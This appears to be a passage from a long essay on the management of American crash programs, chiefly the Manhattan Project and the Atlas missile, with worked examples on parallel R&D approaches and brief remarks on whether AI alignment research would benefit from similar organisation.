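# Management and leadership in successful crash programs, and whether AI alignment research needs the same

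## What crash programs are and which management features are credited

A crash program is a heavily funded effort to reach one technical goal by a deadline, with speed given priority over cost. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, the Atlas and Polaris missiles, and the Apollo moon landings, all American programs from the 1940s to the early 1970s. Officials, journalists and historians have often credited their success to management, and some people who worry about advanced AI now call for their own Manhattan Project. Did these programs succeed because of how their leaders ran them, and would AI alignment research benefit from the same approach?

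In November 1968, eight months before the first Moon landing, the journal *Science* suggested that the space program's most valuable spin-off might be better knowledge of how to plan and coordinate large undertakings. Roger Launius, then NASA's chief historian, quotes the remark in his foreword to NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the transcript of a workshop with Apollo's managers, and calls Apollo "a triumph of management". Days after the landing, the columnist Tom Wicker wrote that "concentration of effort and control" had assured Apollo's success, and that the same concentration might work on some useful project on Earth. The political scientist Logsdon (1970) discussed Wicker's suggestion more cautiously in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, suggesting that Apollo might have been a once-in-a-generation coincidence of circumstances.

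### The programs

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and aimed to build an atomic bomb, at first for fear that Germany would build one. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers managed it. It cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress. At its peak it employed nearly one American in a thousand, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

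Atlas was the US Air Force's first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Brigadier General Bernard Schriever took charge of the program in 1954 with top priority from Washington, and the missile entered service in 1959. NASA later borrowed much of its management approach from the Air Force's missile programs.

Polaris was the Navy's counterpart, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire. Rear Admiral William Raborn led the program from late 1955, and the first submarine armed with Polaris went on patrol in November 1960. The missile eventually equipped 41 submarines. The program produced PERT, a scheduling method that project managers still use.

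In May 1961, President Kennedy set Apollo's goal of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Stine dates the program from 1960 to 1973 and puts its cost at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. James Webb led NASA for most of that time. At its height, the NASA system included 400,000 people inside and outside government, according to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*.

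Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes studying how to train a model to behave well, how to test whether it does, and how to examine its internal workings for signs that it does not. The companies that train the most capable models (the frontier labs) do some of this research, and universities, nonprofit groups and government institutes do the rest. Nobody directs the whole field, and it has no agreed deadline, although the pace of AI progress may in effect set one.

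### Four features, and how to check for them

People who praise the management of these programs tend to conflate several features. Four of these come up often, and each needs a definition strict enough that a program could fail to meet it.

Central authority means that one person or one small office decides on the budget, the schedule and technical disputes for the whole program. At NASA, Launius writes, this authority covered everything from design and procurement to spare parts and training. The evidence for it is a record of disputes between contributors showing that someone could settle them and withhold money from whoever ignored the decision. An organization chart is not enough. The project offices that the Air Force ordered for every major weapon in 1951 would not qualify, because each had two officers in charge, one from the development command and one from the procurement command,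 and neither had authority over the other. The regulation called one or the other the "team captain", depending on the stage of the work, but a dispute between them could go all the way up to headquarters.

Systems engineering is the technical work of specifying, dividing and fitting together a whole system, as distinct from designing its parts. Rockets made it necessary. The historian Johnson explains in *The Secret of Apollo* that a rocket engine shakes the entire vehicle at a wide range of nearly random frequencies. The shaking broke both structural joints and electrical connections, so neither the propulsion expert nor the electrical engineer could fix the problem alone. Many problems arose at interfaces, the boundaries where two components, or the two organizations that make them, must fit together. The loss of Ranger 6, an unmanned moon probe, shows how obscure such a fault could be.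 During launch, propellant ignited outside the first stage and shorted some badly protected pins on a connector that had linked the rocket to its ground equipment. The pins' circuits ran into the spacecraft, which failed three days later as it neared the moon. A program has systems engineering if it documents its interfaces and has a group that is responsible for the whole system but for none of the parts.

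Configuration control means that nobody may change an agreed design until a named board has reviewed how the change would affect everything else. Engineers introduced it to keep parts compatible after early missiles repeatedly exploded. Managers then began to demand cost and schedule figures with every proposed change, so it became a way to control budgets too. Signs of configuration control are a written baseline design, a board with named members, and changes that the board refused.

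The last feature, concentrated talent, is the hardest to define because it covers both recruiting the ablest people in a field and putting them in one place. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did both, as did Peenemünde, the German rocket center. After the war, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán told the US Army Air Forces that the lesson of Peenemünde was to unite experts in every relevant specialty under one leadership, with their own workshops and test sites. Apollo fits much less well. Webb liked to point out that 90 to 95 percent of its work went outside government, and politics helped spread the contracts around the country. Apollo mostly concentrated control, so recruiting the ablest people and putting them in one place need to be checked separately.

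Johnson calls the American aerospace version of this approach systems management. He defines it as a set of structures and processes to "rapidly produce a novel but dependable technological artifact within a predictable budget". A different group pushed for each of these qualities. Military officers wanted speed because they had to answer a threat, and scientists wanted novelty because their work was discovery. Engineers wanted a dependable product, and managers wanted a predictable cost.

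In the early 1950s officers and scientists had the most influence, and they favored concurrency, which means doing research, design, production and training at the same time. By 1959 Congress was asking why missiles that cost far more than predicted failed more than half the time, and engineers and managers gained influence. The products that followed were still expensive, but they worked more often and their cost came closer to the forecast. On this account, much of what people now admire as crash-program management was introduced to correct the crash phase, after the focus on speed alone had led to a series of explosions.

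In *Lost Roots*, the management scholars Lenfle and Loch argue that modern project management assumes the mission and the system are clearly defined at the outset and the work is then carried out in phases, but that the famous projects which supposedly founded the discipline did not work this way. In their introduction, which Lloyd (2013) quotes at length in *Lost Roots of Project Management*, they say that the Manhattan Project "did not even remotely correspond" to today's standard practice, and that both it and the first ballistic missile projects relied on trial and error and on pursuing several solutions to one problem in parallel. If they are right, some of the credit for these programs' success has gone to procedures that the programs did not use.

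### Three kinds of work

Whether a management method suits a task depends on how much anyone knows about the answer beforehand. Three kinds of work need separating here.

One is building to a known design, which is how the Army Air Corps bought aircraft between the world wars. A contractor built a prototype, the Air Corps tested it and asked for changes, and the contractor built a second prototype. The factory produced the aircraft in quantity only after the Air Corps had approved the second prototype, when the remaining questions were about cost, quality and dates.

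Another kind of work is developing a new machine from known science, and Apollo is the standard example. Logsdon reports that the experts who advised the White House in 1961 thought Apollo needed no technological breakthroughs, only extensions of capabilities already under development or study. He concludes that a government should begin an "Apollo-like" undertaking only when it can establish with some confidence that the goal is feasible. This kind of work can still be very uncertain. When Kennedy announced the goal, NASA had flown one man for fifteen minutes and had not chosen a route to the moon. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston center, recalled at the NASA workshop telling Kennedy that he thought they could perhaps do it but was not sure. His chief engineer, Maxime Faget, said that they "knew what had to be done", though nobody had asked how to do it in ten years.

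The remaining kind is research in which the form of the answer is unknown. Nobody can specify the result, divide the work among contractors or predict which problems will arise (this last condition is called unforeseeable uncertainty). In 1971 President Nixon asked for the same kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the moon. The biologist Sol Spiegelman thought the push premature and compared it to attempting a moon landing without Newton's laws of gravity (quoted by the blogger John D. Cook). The cancer researcher Lewis Cantley made a similar comparison, to a moon shot announced in 1820 (Time, 2013).

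People have disagreed about how far money and organization can force this third kind of work. In 1962 Norair Lulejian, an Air Force colonel, asked whether one could "plan and actually schedule inventions", and answered that in most instances one could, at a high price. The historian of computing Haigh (2019) argues in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* that fundamental scientific breakthroughs do not arrive on a fixed timescale, so no schedule can depend on them. Both positions could be true, because Lulejian was talking about weapons technology, where the physics was mostly settled. An invention there may be closer to Apollo's guidance computer than to a theory of cancer.

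Real programs mix the kinds. The Manhattan Project began only a few years after the discovery of nuclear fission, and its designers faced scientific unknowns. Yet around 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that made the bomb's fuel, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Alignment research is probably mixed as well. Running a fixed set of safety tests on each new model is close to work from a known design, but nobody yet knows what would convincingly demonstrate that a system much more capable than its overseers will do as they intend. People who know the field well disagree about how much of it falls into each kind, and the answer matters a great deal for what follows.

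### Why the successes are hard to learn from

Four famous successes with strong central direction may be no evidence that central direction helps. Suppose that governments start fifty ambitious programs, forty with a powerful central office and ten without, and that one in five succeeds in each group. Eight of the ten successes will have had a central office, so anyone who studies only the successes may credit the office, although it made no difference in this example. To tell whether a feature helps, one has to compare how often programs succeed with it and without it, which requires counting the failures. Failures attract fewer books and congressional hearings. Wellerstein observed in 2013 that hardly a week passed without somebody calling for a new Manhattan Project, for anything from solar power to nutritional supplements, while few people held up the war on cancer as a model.

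Histories of successful programs also rely on accounts from the people who ran them. Webb, for example, often said that Apollo's technical problems were within reach and that managing the skills was the harder part. He may well have been right, but as the manager he was judging the importance of his own work.

A separate difficulty is that the four features came in a bundle with other advantages. The programs had large budgets, first call on scarce people and materials, an enemy to beat, and in Apollo's case a goal that engineers had already judged feasible. Stine's comparison with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s shows how hard it is to pull these apart:

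| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Federal energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion over 5 years | $98 billion over 14 years | $118 billion over 35 years |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Goal | One: a bomb | One: a landing and safe return | Several, sometimes in conflict |
| Customer | Government | Government | Private buyers |

Energy research cost the most in total, and its annual spending from 1975 to 1980 was about the same as Apollo's average, yet most observers judge it the least successful of the three. So money alone does not explain the difference. The energy effort also lacked a single goal and a guaranteed customer, and the threat behind it was mainly economic, so there are at least three possible explanations other than management.

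These management features also depend on a program's other advantages. Webb could settle disputes at NASA partly because Kennedy backed him. Two disputes went up to Kennedy, and he sided with Webb both times. The first arose when the president's science adviser challenged NASA's choice of route to the moon, and the second when the head of manned space flight went to the press for more money. Lambright reports that Webb considered lasting political support the main factor in whether Apollo would succeed. Central authority like Webb's is hard to copy without a president who wants the result.

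The most informative cases are therefore those that break the pattern. If a well-funded program had central authority, systems engineering, configuration control and concentrated talent but still failed, those features are not sufficient, and any feature that a successful program lacked is not necessary. A failure that lacked the features fits the management explanation but tests it only weakly. Europe's Europa rocket of the 1960s, for example, never reached orbit, and its central secretariat could neither award contracts nor direct the engineering. But the project had also started as a surplus British missile that needed a new use, and it had nothing close to Apollo's money or presidential backing. Better evidence would come from a program that changed its management, or whose close successor did, while the money, people and goal stayed roughly the same.

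## The Manhattan Project: Groves, Oppenheimer and parallel approaches

The Manhattan Project changed its management twice while its goal stayed the same. In September 1942 the Army put one officer in charge of work that soldiers and civilian scientists had been running separately. In the summer of 1944 the project's leaders reorganized the bomb laboratory and the uranium plants. The effect of the 1942 change is hard to judge because the project also received more money and higher priority at the time. The 1944 reorganization is better evidence of management's effect, since the people in charge and the resources were much the same before and after.

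### What Groves could decide

The officer was Leslie Groves, a colonel whom the Army promoted to brigadier general within days. He had just spent two years overseeing the Army's domestic construction program, which included the Pentagon. Norris (2008), in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, puts the cost of that program at more than $8 billion, four times the eventual cost of the bomb.

Groves had orders to take "complete charge of the entire project". In a biographical chapter, Norris describes how the job grew from building factories to running a security and intelligence service, supervising all the research and weapon design, and finally commanding the bomber unit.

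Two small groups oversaw his work. One was the Top Policy Group. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members were the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff and two scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush headed the government's wartime research office, and Conant chaired its weapons committee.

The other group, the Military Policy Committee, was closer to the work. Bush chaired it with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were an admiral, a major general and Groves. An account on the Nuclear Museum's website compares it to a board of directors.

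Under Groves, Colonel James Marshall headed the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that gave the project its name. Other engineer officers supervised work at the sites. Private firms designed, built and ran most of the plants. DuPont, for example, was responsible for the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. In late 1942 a panel of industrial engineers advised giving each operating company full responsibility and matching authority for its part. Norris describes the arrangement as decentralized, but with clear lines of command to the top. Groves kept his Washington office small, did most business by telephone or in person, and made decisions without waiting for staff studies.

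Two episodes show that this authority was real. In October 1942 Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was the weakest of several methods being studied for enriching uranium and could be dropped. Its supporters put up a long and bitter fight. On 12 November the committee cancelled it on the recommendation of Groves and Conant, according to Atomic Archive. Later, when workers had almost finished installing machines in a new factory that was to make a critical part for another enrichment method, Groves concluded that a different design would be better and had the machines torn out and replaced.

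People above Groves still decided matters of large sums, legal liability and foreign relations. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), Bush and the Military Policy Committee asked the president for $315 million from Congress, permission to sign contracts beyond the funds in hand, a government promise to cover contractors' losses, and instructions on how much to tell the British.

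In 1958, when the United States was rushing to build ballistic missiles, Groves published his rules for such programs. He advised putting one man in charge, with "absolute authority" and a small advisory committee. On paper, his own committee had been more than advisory. It had "general charge" of the work, and Groves had "executive charge" under it. It is hard to say how much this mattered in practice, since Groves sat on the committee and it followed his advice on the centrifuge. But following his rules literally would give a manager more formal power than Groves had.

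### Secrecy and open discussion

Groves also told his readers to compartmentalize, letting people know only what they need for their own task. The main purpose was security, but Norris thinks it also kept people focused on their assignments.

The theoretical physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory. In early 1943 he began to assemble a staff that *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes as a mixture of American and foreign-born physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, along with military technical experts. Norris counts eight people across the whole project who had already won a Nobel Prize and more than a dozen who won one later.

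The scientists wanted information to move freely. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium where staff heard how other groups' work was going. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes a study by the sociologists Charles Thorpe and Steven Shapin, who found that almost everyone at the laboratory wanted to understand how their specialty fitted into the whole. Groves tolerated the meetings, mainly because he thought they kept up morale and a sense of common purpose.

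The project kept strict secrecy between its parts but allowed relative openness within the part that had the hardest research to do. This arrangement had benefits, but an engineer who knew only one enrichment process could easily miss that its product might be useful to another. Oppenheimer pointed out this possibility in 1944. He ran none of the enrichment plants but could see what all of them were failing to deliver.

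### An estimate good to a factor of ten

The bomb needed a material whose atoms would split in a fast chain reaction, and there were two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it requires exploiting a tiny difference in mass. In 1941 scientists knew of seven ways to do this. Plutonium, discovered only that year, has to be made in a nuclear reactor and then extracted chemically. Chemists at the University of Chicago were studying twelve ways to extract it when construction of the plants began.

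Groves visited Chicago on 5 October 1942 and asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate how much material one bomb would need. He expected a margin of error of around 25 or 50 percent. They told him their estimate was good to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the right figure could be anywhere from 10 pounds to 1,000. In his memoir, which Lenfle quotes, Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

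Managers ordinarily plan a project from a specification, which they use to work out the tasks, then their cost and duration, and then a schedule. Nobody could write a specification for the Manhattan Project's factories, because their capacity depended on how much fissile material a bomb needed, and the top of the estimated range was a hundred times the bottom. In June 1942 the scientists estimated that the bomb's core would weigh 5 to 10 kilograms. By December they thought that the minimum was about 15 kilograms and that an efficient bomb would need 25, so the plants had to be bigger.

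That December, the committee estimated that the whole program would cost about $400 million, while warning that too much was unknown for even an approximate figure. The actual cost was about five times as much. The committee also saw a good chance that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July of that year. The schedule held because the government was willing to spend more to deal with nearly all of the surprises.

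Groves and his contractors saved time by designing plants before the research was done. Engineers usually tested a process in the laboratory, then in a small pilot plant, then at full size. In November 1942, the committee decided to skip the pilot stage for three of the methods. A ten-stage trial unit for one enrichment process, gaseous diffusion, was due in mid-1943, but the committee planned to start on the full 4,600-stage plant without waiting for it. Minutes signed by Groves (1943) record an agreement in August 1943 that all work should go ahead "full blast" despite gaps in the science. At Hanford, DuPont designed and built the plant while it was still developing the components and others were working out the science behind them.

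Groves said he always set completion dates he was sure nobody could meet, so that nobody would relax. Such a schedule is useless as a forecast, and a manager who measured progress against it would learn little, because every part of the project would be late.

This haste could be costly even for a project with plenty of money, as the replaced factory machinery shows, so treating it as a proven technique would be a mistake. Norris adds that during the Cold War, congressional committees blamed the same practice for wasting billions of dollars on planes, missiles and tanks that often turned out defective.

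### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

The other response to ignorance was to pursue several solutions at once. In the spring of 1942 Conant wrote to Bush about the five methods being studied for making bomb material. He said they all looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. Dropping some of them now might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

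Suppose each approach has a 30 percent chance of working, independent of whether the others work. A single approach fails 70 percent of the time. Two both fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time, so at least one works 51 percent of the time. With *n* approaches, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

Now suppose instead that every approach depends on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being false. If it is false, all of them fail. If it is true, each works with a probability of 60 percent. A single approach still succeeds 30 percent of the time, but adding more helps much less:

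| Number of approaches | Success if independent | Gain from the last one | Success with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points | 49% |

Each extra approach adds less to the chance of success than the one before, even when the approaches are independent. With the shared assumption, four approaches are slightly less likely to produce a success than two independent ones, and no number of them can raise the chance above 50 percent. The number of projects in a portfolio is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless one also knows what could make them all fail together.

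The Manhattan Project's parallel approaches all depended on a few kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium exploding. The project's physicists put the chance at 95 percent or better for uranium-235 and were somewhat less sure about plutonium. The remaining doubts were mostly about which machinery would produce enough material in time. Very different machines are more likely to fail independently, so parallel work was a better bet than it would have been if the physics had been in serious doubt.

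A second requirement is that experts cannot reliably pick the winner beforehand, since otherwise the project should have backed only that method. The record suggests that they could not. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best. Less than a year later the project had dropped the centrifuge, although long after the war it became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking enriched uranium.

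The panel of engineers who reviewed the project in November 1942 thought that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance. They did not consider electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort atoms by mass, practical for producing military quantities unless its capacity rose about fivefold. Minutes signed by Groves (1942) show that the committee went ahead with an electromagnetic plant anyway, to get at least a little material early. That plant later did the final stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

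The general case for this strategy came from RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) treated development as a series of decisions in which a manager starts several projects while they are cheap, learns from them and then drops the weaker ones. He thought the strategy was most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance sought is large, there is considerable doubt about which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. According to RAND's summary, early work must also be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

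Scherer reconstructs a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. In it, the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test, after which its quality is known. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. If several are good, the Air Force picks one and abandons the rest.

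With one prototype, the expected cost is $10 million plus 40 percent of $50 million plus 60 percent of $100 million, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are bad is only 36 percent. The second prototype adds $10 million but saves $12 million on average in later development. The table extends the same arithmetic to other plans and shows the effect of pricing each month at $1 million, as Nelson did:

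| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total with time priced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Nelson's most striking result is that two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one. Three are best once time is given a dollar value. The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype and starting another only if the first proves bad. This plan is the cheapest in the table and also the slowest. It costs about $8 million less than building two prototypes at once but takes about 15 months longer, so the case for parallel work depends heavily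 on what those months are worth.

Nelson was aware of this. In a passage Lenfle quotes, he advised doing more background research before starting development when time is not very important. His RAND colleagues used similar arguments against centralized planning of weapons research, while General Schriever of the Atlas program denied that speed cost extra.

Nelson used the atomic bomb as an illustration, and it fits his conditions about large advances and doubtful alternatives very well, but not the one about cheap prototypes. In the most expensive part of the program, the project ran its alternatives side by side as full-sized factories, often without first testing small versions. That made sense only because the government feared that Germany would get the bomb first and was willing to pay almost anything to save time. A program with a limited budget would do better to follow Nelson's model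 than the Manhattan Project's, and pay for many small trials and few large ones.

### The test of 1944

By the spring of 1944 the parallel approaches were in trouble. None of the processes for enriching uranium was working well enough, and the gun-type design for the plutonium bomb was about to prove unworkable.

Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a gun design, in which explosives fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. This was the most familiar technology, and the scientists expected it to work with either material. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives surround a plutonium core and crush it. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

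In April the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate seen in earlier samples, which a particle accelerator had made in tiny amounts. At that rate, a chain reaction would begin before the gun had fully brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. Measurements continued until July, but the results were no better. The project then had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and too little enriched uranium for the gun design.

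Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory onto implosion in two weeks and created committees to coordinate the work. He could spare the people because the uranium gun by then needed mostly engineering. On 18 July he wrote to Groves that work on purifying plutonium for the gun should stop at once, but in a way that would let the laboratory restart it within the next month and lose no more than a month. He wanted that option because the measurements were new and he thought the scientists might have misread them.

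A single director with clear authority made it easier to redirect the laboratory, but other things helped too. Nearly everyone Oppenheimer needed was already at Los Alamos, and the colloquium had probably given many of them some idea of the problem. The backup group had been working for more than a year and had important results to build on. Without that group, Oppenheimer would have had the power to redirect the laboratory but no promising approach to turn to. The evidence does not show how much each advantage contributed.

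The crisis also had an unusually clear trigger. Anyone with the right instruments could measure the rate of spontaneous fission, and that rate ruled out the plutonium gun. In a field where people disagree about whether an approach has failed, as may often happen in alignment research, a director with the same authority could just as quickly move everyone in the wrong direction.

The uranium work changed in a different way. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that they try thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes using a difference in temperature. The project had initially passed over this method as less promising, though the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it independently for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer thought the product would make better raw material for the other plants.

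Groves appointed a committee to look at Abelson's work and hired an engineering firm to build a plant, codenamed S-50, beside the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, which could supply it with power. The firm had 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. S-50 began producing in early 1945 and at first fed the electromagnetic plant, Y-12. K-25 started up in January and fed Y-12 as well. In February the committee responsible for production concluded that it would be best to run all three in sequence, from S-50 to K-25 to Y-12, and in April K-25's performance confirmed this.

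The processes could be joined because each took in uranium and put out uranium with a larger share of the useful isotope, so no plant needed a redesign to accept another's product. Lenfle points out that this is often not possible. The gun and implosion designs had no such common product, so the laboratory could only choose between them or finish both. Joining the plants also gave up some of the insurance of parallel approaches, since a breakdown in one could now reduce the output of the next.

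Lenfle uses these events to correct the theory of parallel approaches, which Nelson and most later writers treated as a race in which the manager eventually picks a winner. In 1944 the leaders instead combined three approaches, switched people from one design to another, and added a method they had earlier rejected. A list of options drawn up at the start would not have included the solution that worked. Lenfle concludes that parallel work requires continuous management and a powerful structure in charge of the whole project.

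The argument is strongest for the uranium plants. Different organizations had developed the processes, one of them outside the project, and the people responsible for each had good reasons to want their own to win. Somebody had to be able to make K-25 a supplier to its rival and to pay for S-50 within weeks. But a single case cannot establish that a strong center was indispensable. Lenfle does not compare the project with a similar effort that lacked one, and he takes part of his account from Groves's own memoir. Perhaps independent organizations that shared their results freely would have found the same combination, though it is hard to believe they would have built it in 90 days.

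### Did the project found modern project management?

Textbooks often trace the discipline of project management to the Manhattan Project. The working paper that Lloyd quotes makes the typical claim that the project displayed the principles of organization, planning and direction that shaped today's standard practices. Lenfle and Loch deny that the project worked this way. They trace today's emphasis on control to Robert McNamara's Defense Department in the 1960s. NASA and the new Project Management Institute then helped make that emphasis standard.

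The evidence on planning supports Lenfle and Loch. The project had no firm specification, its phases overlapped by design, and its manager set deadlines he did not believe in. Configuration control in the strict sense requires an agreed design, and the implosion bomb had none until about the end of February 1945, less than five months before the test. The Polaris program introduced the PERT scheduling method more than a decade later.

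The textbooks have a better case on organization. The project had one responsible manager, a small central staff, contractors with real authority over their own parts of the work, and a short chain of command to the president. Norris believes that the secret to its success, if there was one, was the culture of the Corps of Engineers and the quality of its officers, who were used to very large jobs. He also describes the bomb as essentially a large engineering problem, with solutions based on well-founded but mostly untested theories. That sounds quite different from Lenfle's picture of a search through unknown territory.

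The disagreement is partly about which part of the project to consider. Most of the money and labor went into building plants, and experience building munitions factories and the Pentagon was obviously relevant to that. The uncertainty was about whether the processes would work and how to detonate the bomb, and the leaders dealt with it by having alternatives ready and changing course quickly. Someone organizing a research effort has more to learn from the work on these problems, though it was a much smaller part of the project.

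Even Groves's flexible methods may be hard to copy. In their later chapter *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, Lenfle and Loch (2017) recommend reviving some of them but concede that others may no longer work, because large projects now have to satisfy many more interested parties. Groves had to persuade only a few men in Washington, who all wanted the same thing.

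## The Atlas missile: systems engineering and one line of approval

When the Air Force set out to build its first intercontinental missile in 1954, a committee of scientific advisers under the mathematician John von Neumann told it to copy the Manhattan Project. The committee recommended a new agency in which an unusually able group of scientists and engineers would direct all the technical work. The matter was urgent because hydrogen bomb tests had suggested that a very powerful warhead would soon be light enough for a missile to carry.

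In May the Air Force made Atlas its highest research priority, and in August Bernard Schriever took command of the new organization in an empty church building near Los Angeles airport. One of his first jobs was to assess the Manhattan model. According to Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, he concluded that it was of limited use because a missile combined more kinds of technology than an atomic bomb, and many of them were immature. That may be unfair to Los Alamos, but a missile's engines, airframe, guidance and nose cone do have to work together, and a change to one often affects the rest, whereas one uranium enrichment plant could succeed even if the plant next door failed.

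The Air Force also could not test a few prototypes before ordering the rest, as it did with aircraft. A missile flies only once, so the factory has to be running before anyone knows whether the design works.

### A systems engineer that could not build hardware

Normally the Air Force would have hired one company as prime contractor and let it choose the subcontractors. Convair, an aircraft manufacturer, expected that role. It had been designing Atlas since 1946 and had kept the work going with its own money after the Air Force cancelled the project in 1948. But Schriever thought Convair was keeping the guidance and electronics for itself despite having little experience with either. He also believed that systems engineering called for physicists more than aircraft engineers, and the government could not hire the people he wanted on civil service pay.

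He turned to Ramo-Wooldridge, which Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded in 1953 after leaving Hughes Aircraft. The choice was hardly disinterested, since the firm had done the staff work for von Neumann's committee and Ramo was an old acquaintance of Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who had helped set the committee up.

Three groups then worked side by side. Schriever's military office, the Western Development Division, ran the program. A procurement office from the Air Materiel Command, which handled the Air Force's purchasing and supply, negotiated the contracts. Ramo-Wooldridge did the systems engineering and gave technical direction to the companies that made the parts. Convair kept the job of building the airframe and assembling the missile.

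The aircraft companies feared that Ramo-Wooldridge would use its inside knowledge to compete with them, and in February 1955 the Air Force barred it from producing hardware. The ban was a political concession, but it probably also improved Ramo-Wooldridge's advice, because a firm with no engine or guidance system to sell has less reason to favor one design over another. Ramo-Wooldridge still had an interest in finding fault with the contractors, since that helped justify its own contract.

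As late as April 1955, Schriever's officers were unsure exactly what the firm was supposed to do. An October 1956 agreement gave it three functions: solving interface problems between subsystems, checking that designs met the Air Force's objectives, and setting milestones and monitoring progress toward them.

The Atlas nose cone shows what this work could contribute. The nose cone holds the warhead and has to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. Working with the Atomic Energy Commission and other scientists, Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers found that Convair's design would get too hot to test in a laboratory, but a blunter shape would stay cool enough. They then did a series of trade studies, which examine how changing one quantity, such as the weight of the warhead, affects another, such as the damage to the target. The blunt design cut the nose cone's weight from about 7,000 pounds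 to 3,500.

The lighter nose cone allowed a much smaller missile, because a rocket has to lift not only its payload but also the fuel, tanks and engines needed to lift that payload. The required weight of the whole missile fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, and the number of engines from five to three. Each pound saved in the nose cone saved about 63 pounds overall (220,000 ÷ 3,500). A nose cone specialist might well have found the better shape, but someone also had to work out how it affected every other part and have the authority to change those parts.

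Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers also recalculated the flight path that another contractor, the Martin Company, had planned for a second missile, and added 600 miles to its range. These examples are probably more favorable than typical, since Johnson notes that Schriever and the firm documented them because they needed proof that the firm was useful. Even so, halving the weight of a missile that Convair had worked on for years is strong evidence that the program had lacked something.

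### From 38 approvals to one annual plan

Schriever could now settle technical questions, but he still needed permission to spend money. His funds came from five appropriations. In September 1955 he showed Gardner that building test facilities required 38 approvals or concurrences from offices in the Air Force and the Defense Department.

The two men formed a study group under Hyde Gillette, a budget official, to recommend something simpler. Schriever later admitted that they had "loaded" it with people who would give the right answers. A more independent committee, under Deputy Secretary of Defense Reuben Robertson, found that the Air Force took an average of 251 days to issue a contract for an industrial facility after receiving the requirements.

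The secretary of defense approved the resulting Gillette Procedures on 8 November 1955. From then on, one Ballistic Missile Committee in his office handled all decisions about the program. Each year Schriever submitted a single development plan that covered budgets, facilities, testing and personnel. Other Air Force commands still received information and provided support, but they could no longer change the program piece by piece. Johnson calls this the Air Force's first full application of project management, because one manager now had both technical and budget authority.

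By 1958 the lead time for industrial facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43. This comes closer than most evidence about crash programs to measuring the effect of a management change, but greater urgency may also have contributed. President Eisenhower had made the missiles the country's top defense priority two months before the new procedures took effect, and the Air Materiel Command had argued that the old channels would work well enough if everyone in them felt the same urgency. Still, urgency alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of more than 80 percent.

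Accounts differ on how much review remained. *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 1*, part of an Air Force unit history, reports that the procedures cut review levels from 42 to 10. The figure of 10 may reflect a different way of counting, or reviews that continued below the committee.

Schriever also faced less resistance than a manager in his position might expect. Many Air Force officers did not take ballistic missiles seriously enough to fight over them. Some who did take them seriously supported the procedures because they feared that Gardner would otherwise create another Manhattan Project with himself in charge. Schriever did not win every dispute, however. His organization resisted when procurement staff at headquarters insisted on cost estimates for technical changes, but he gave in at the end of 1956.

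### Buying time with money

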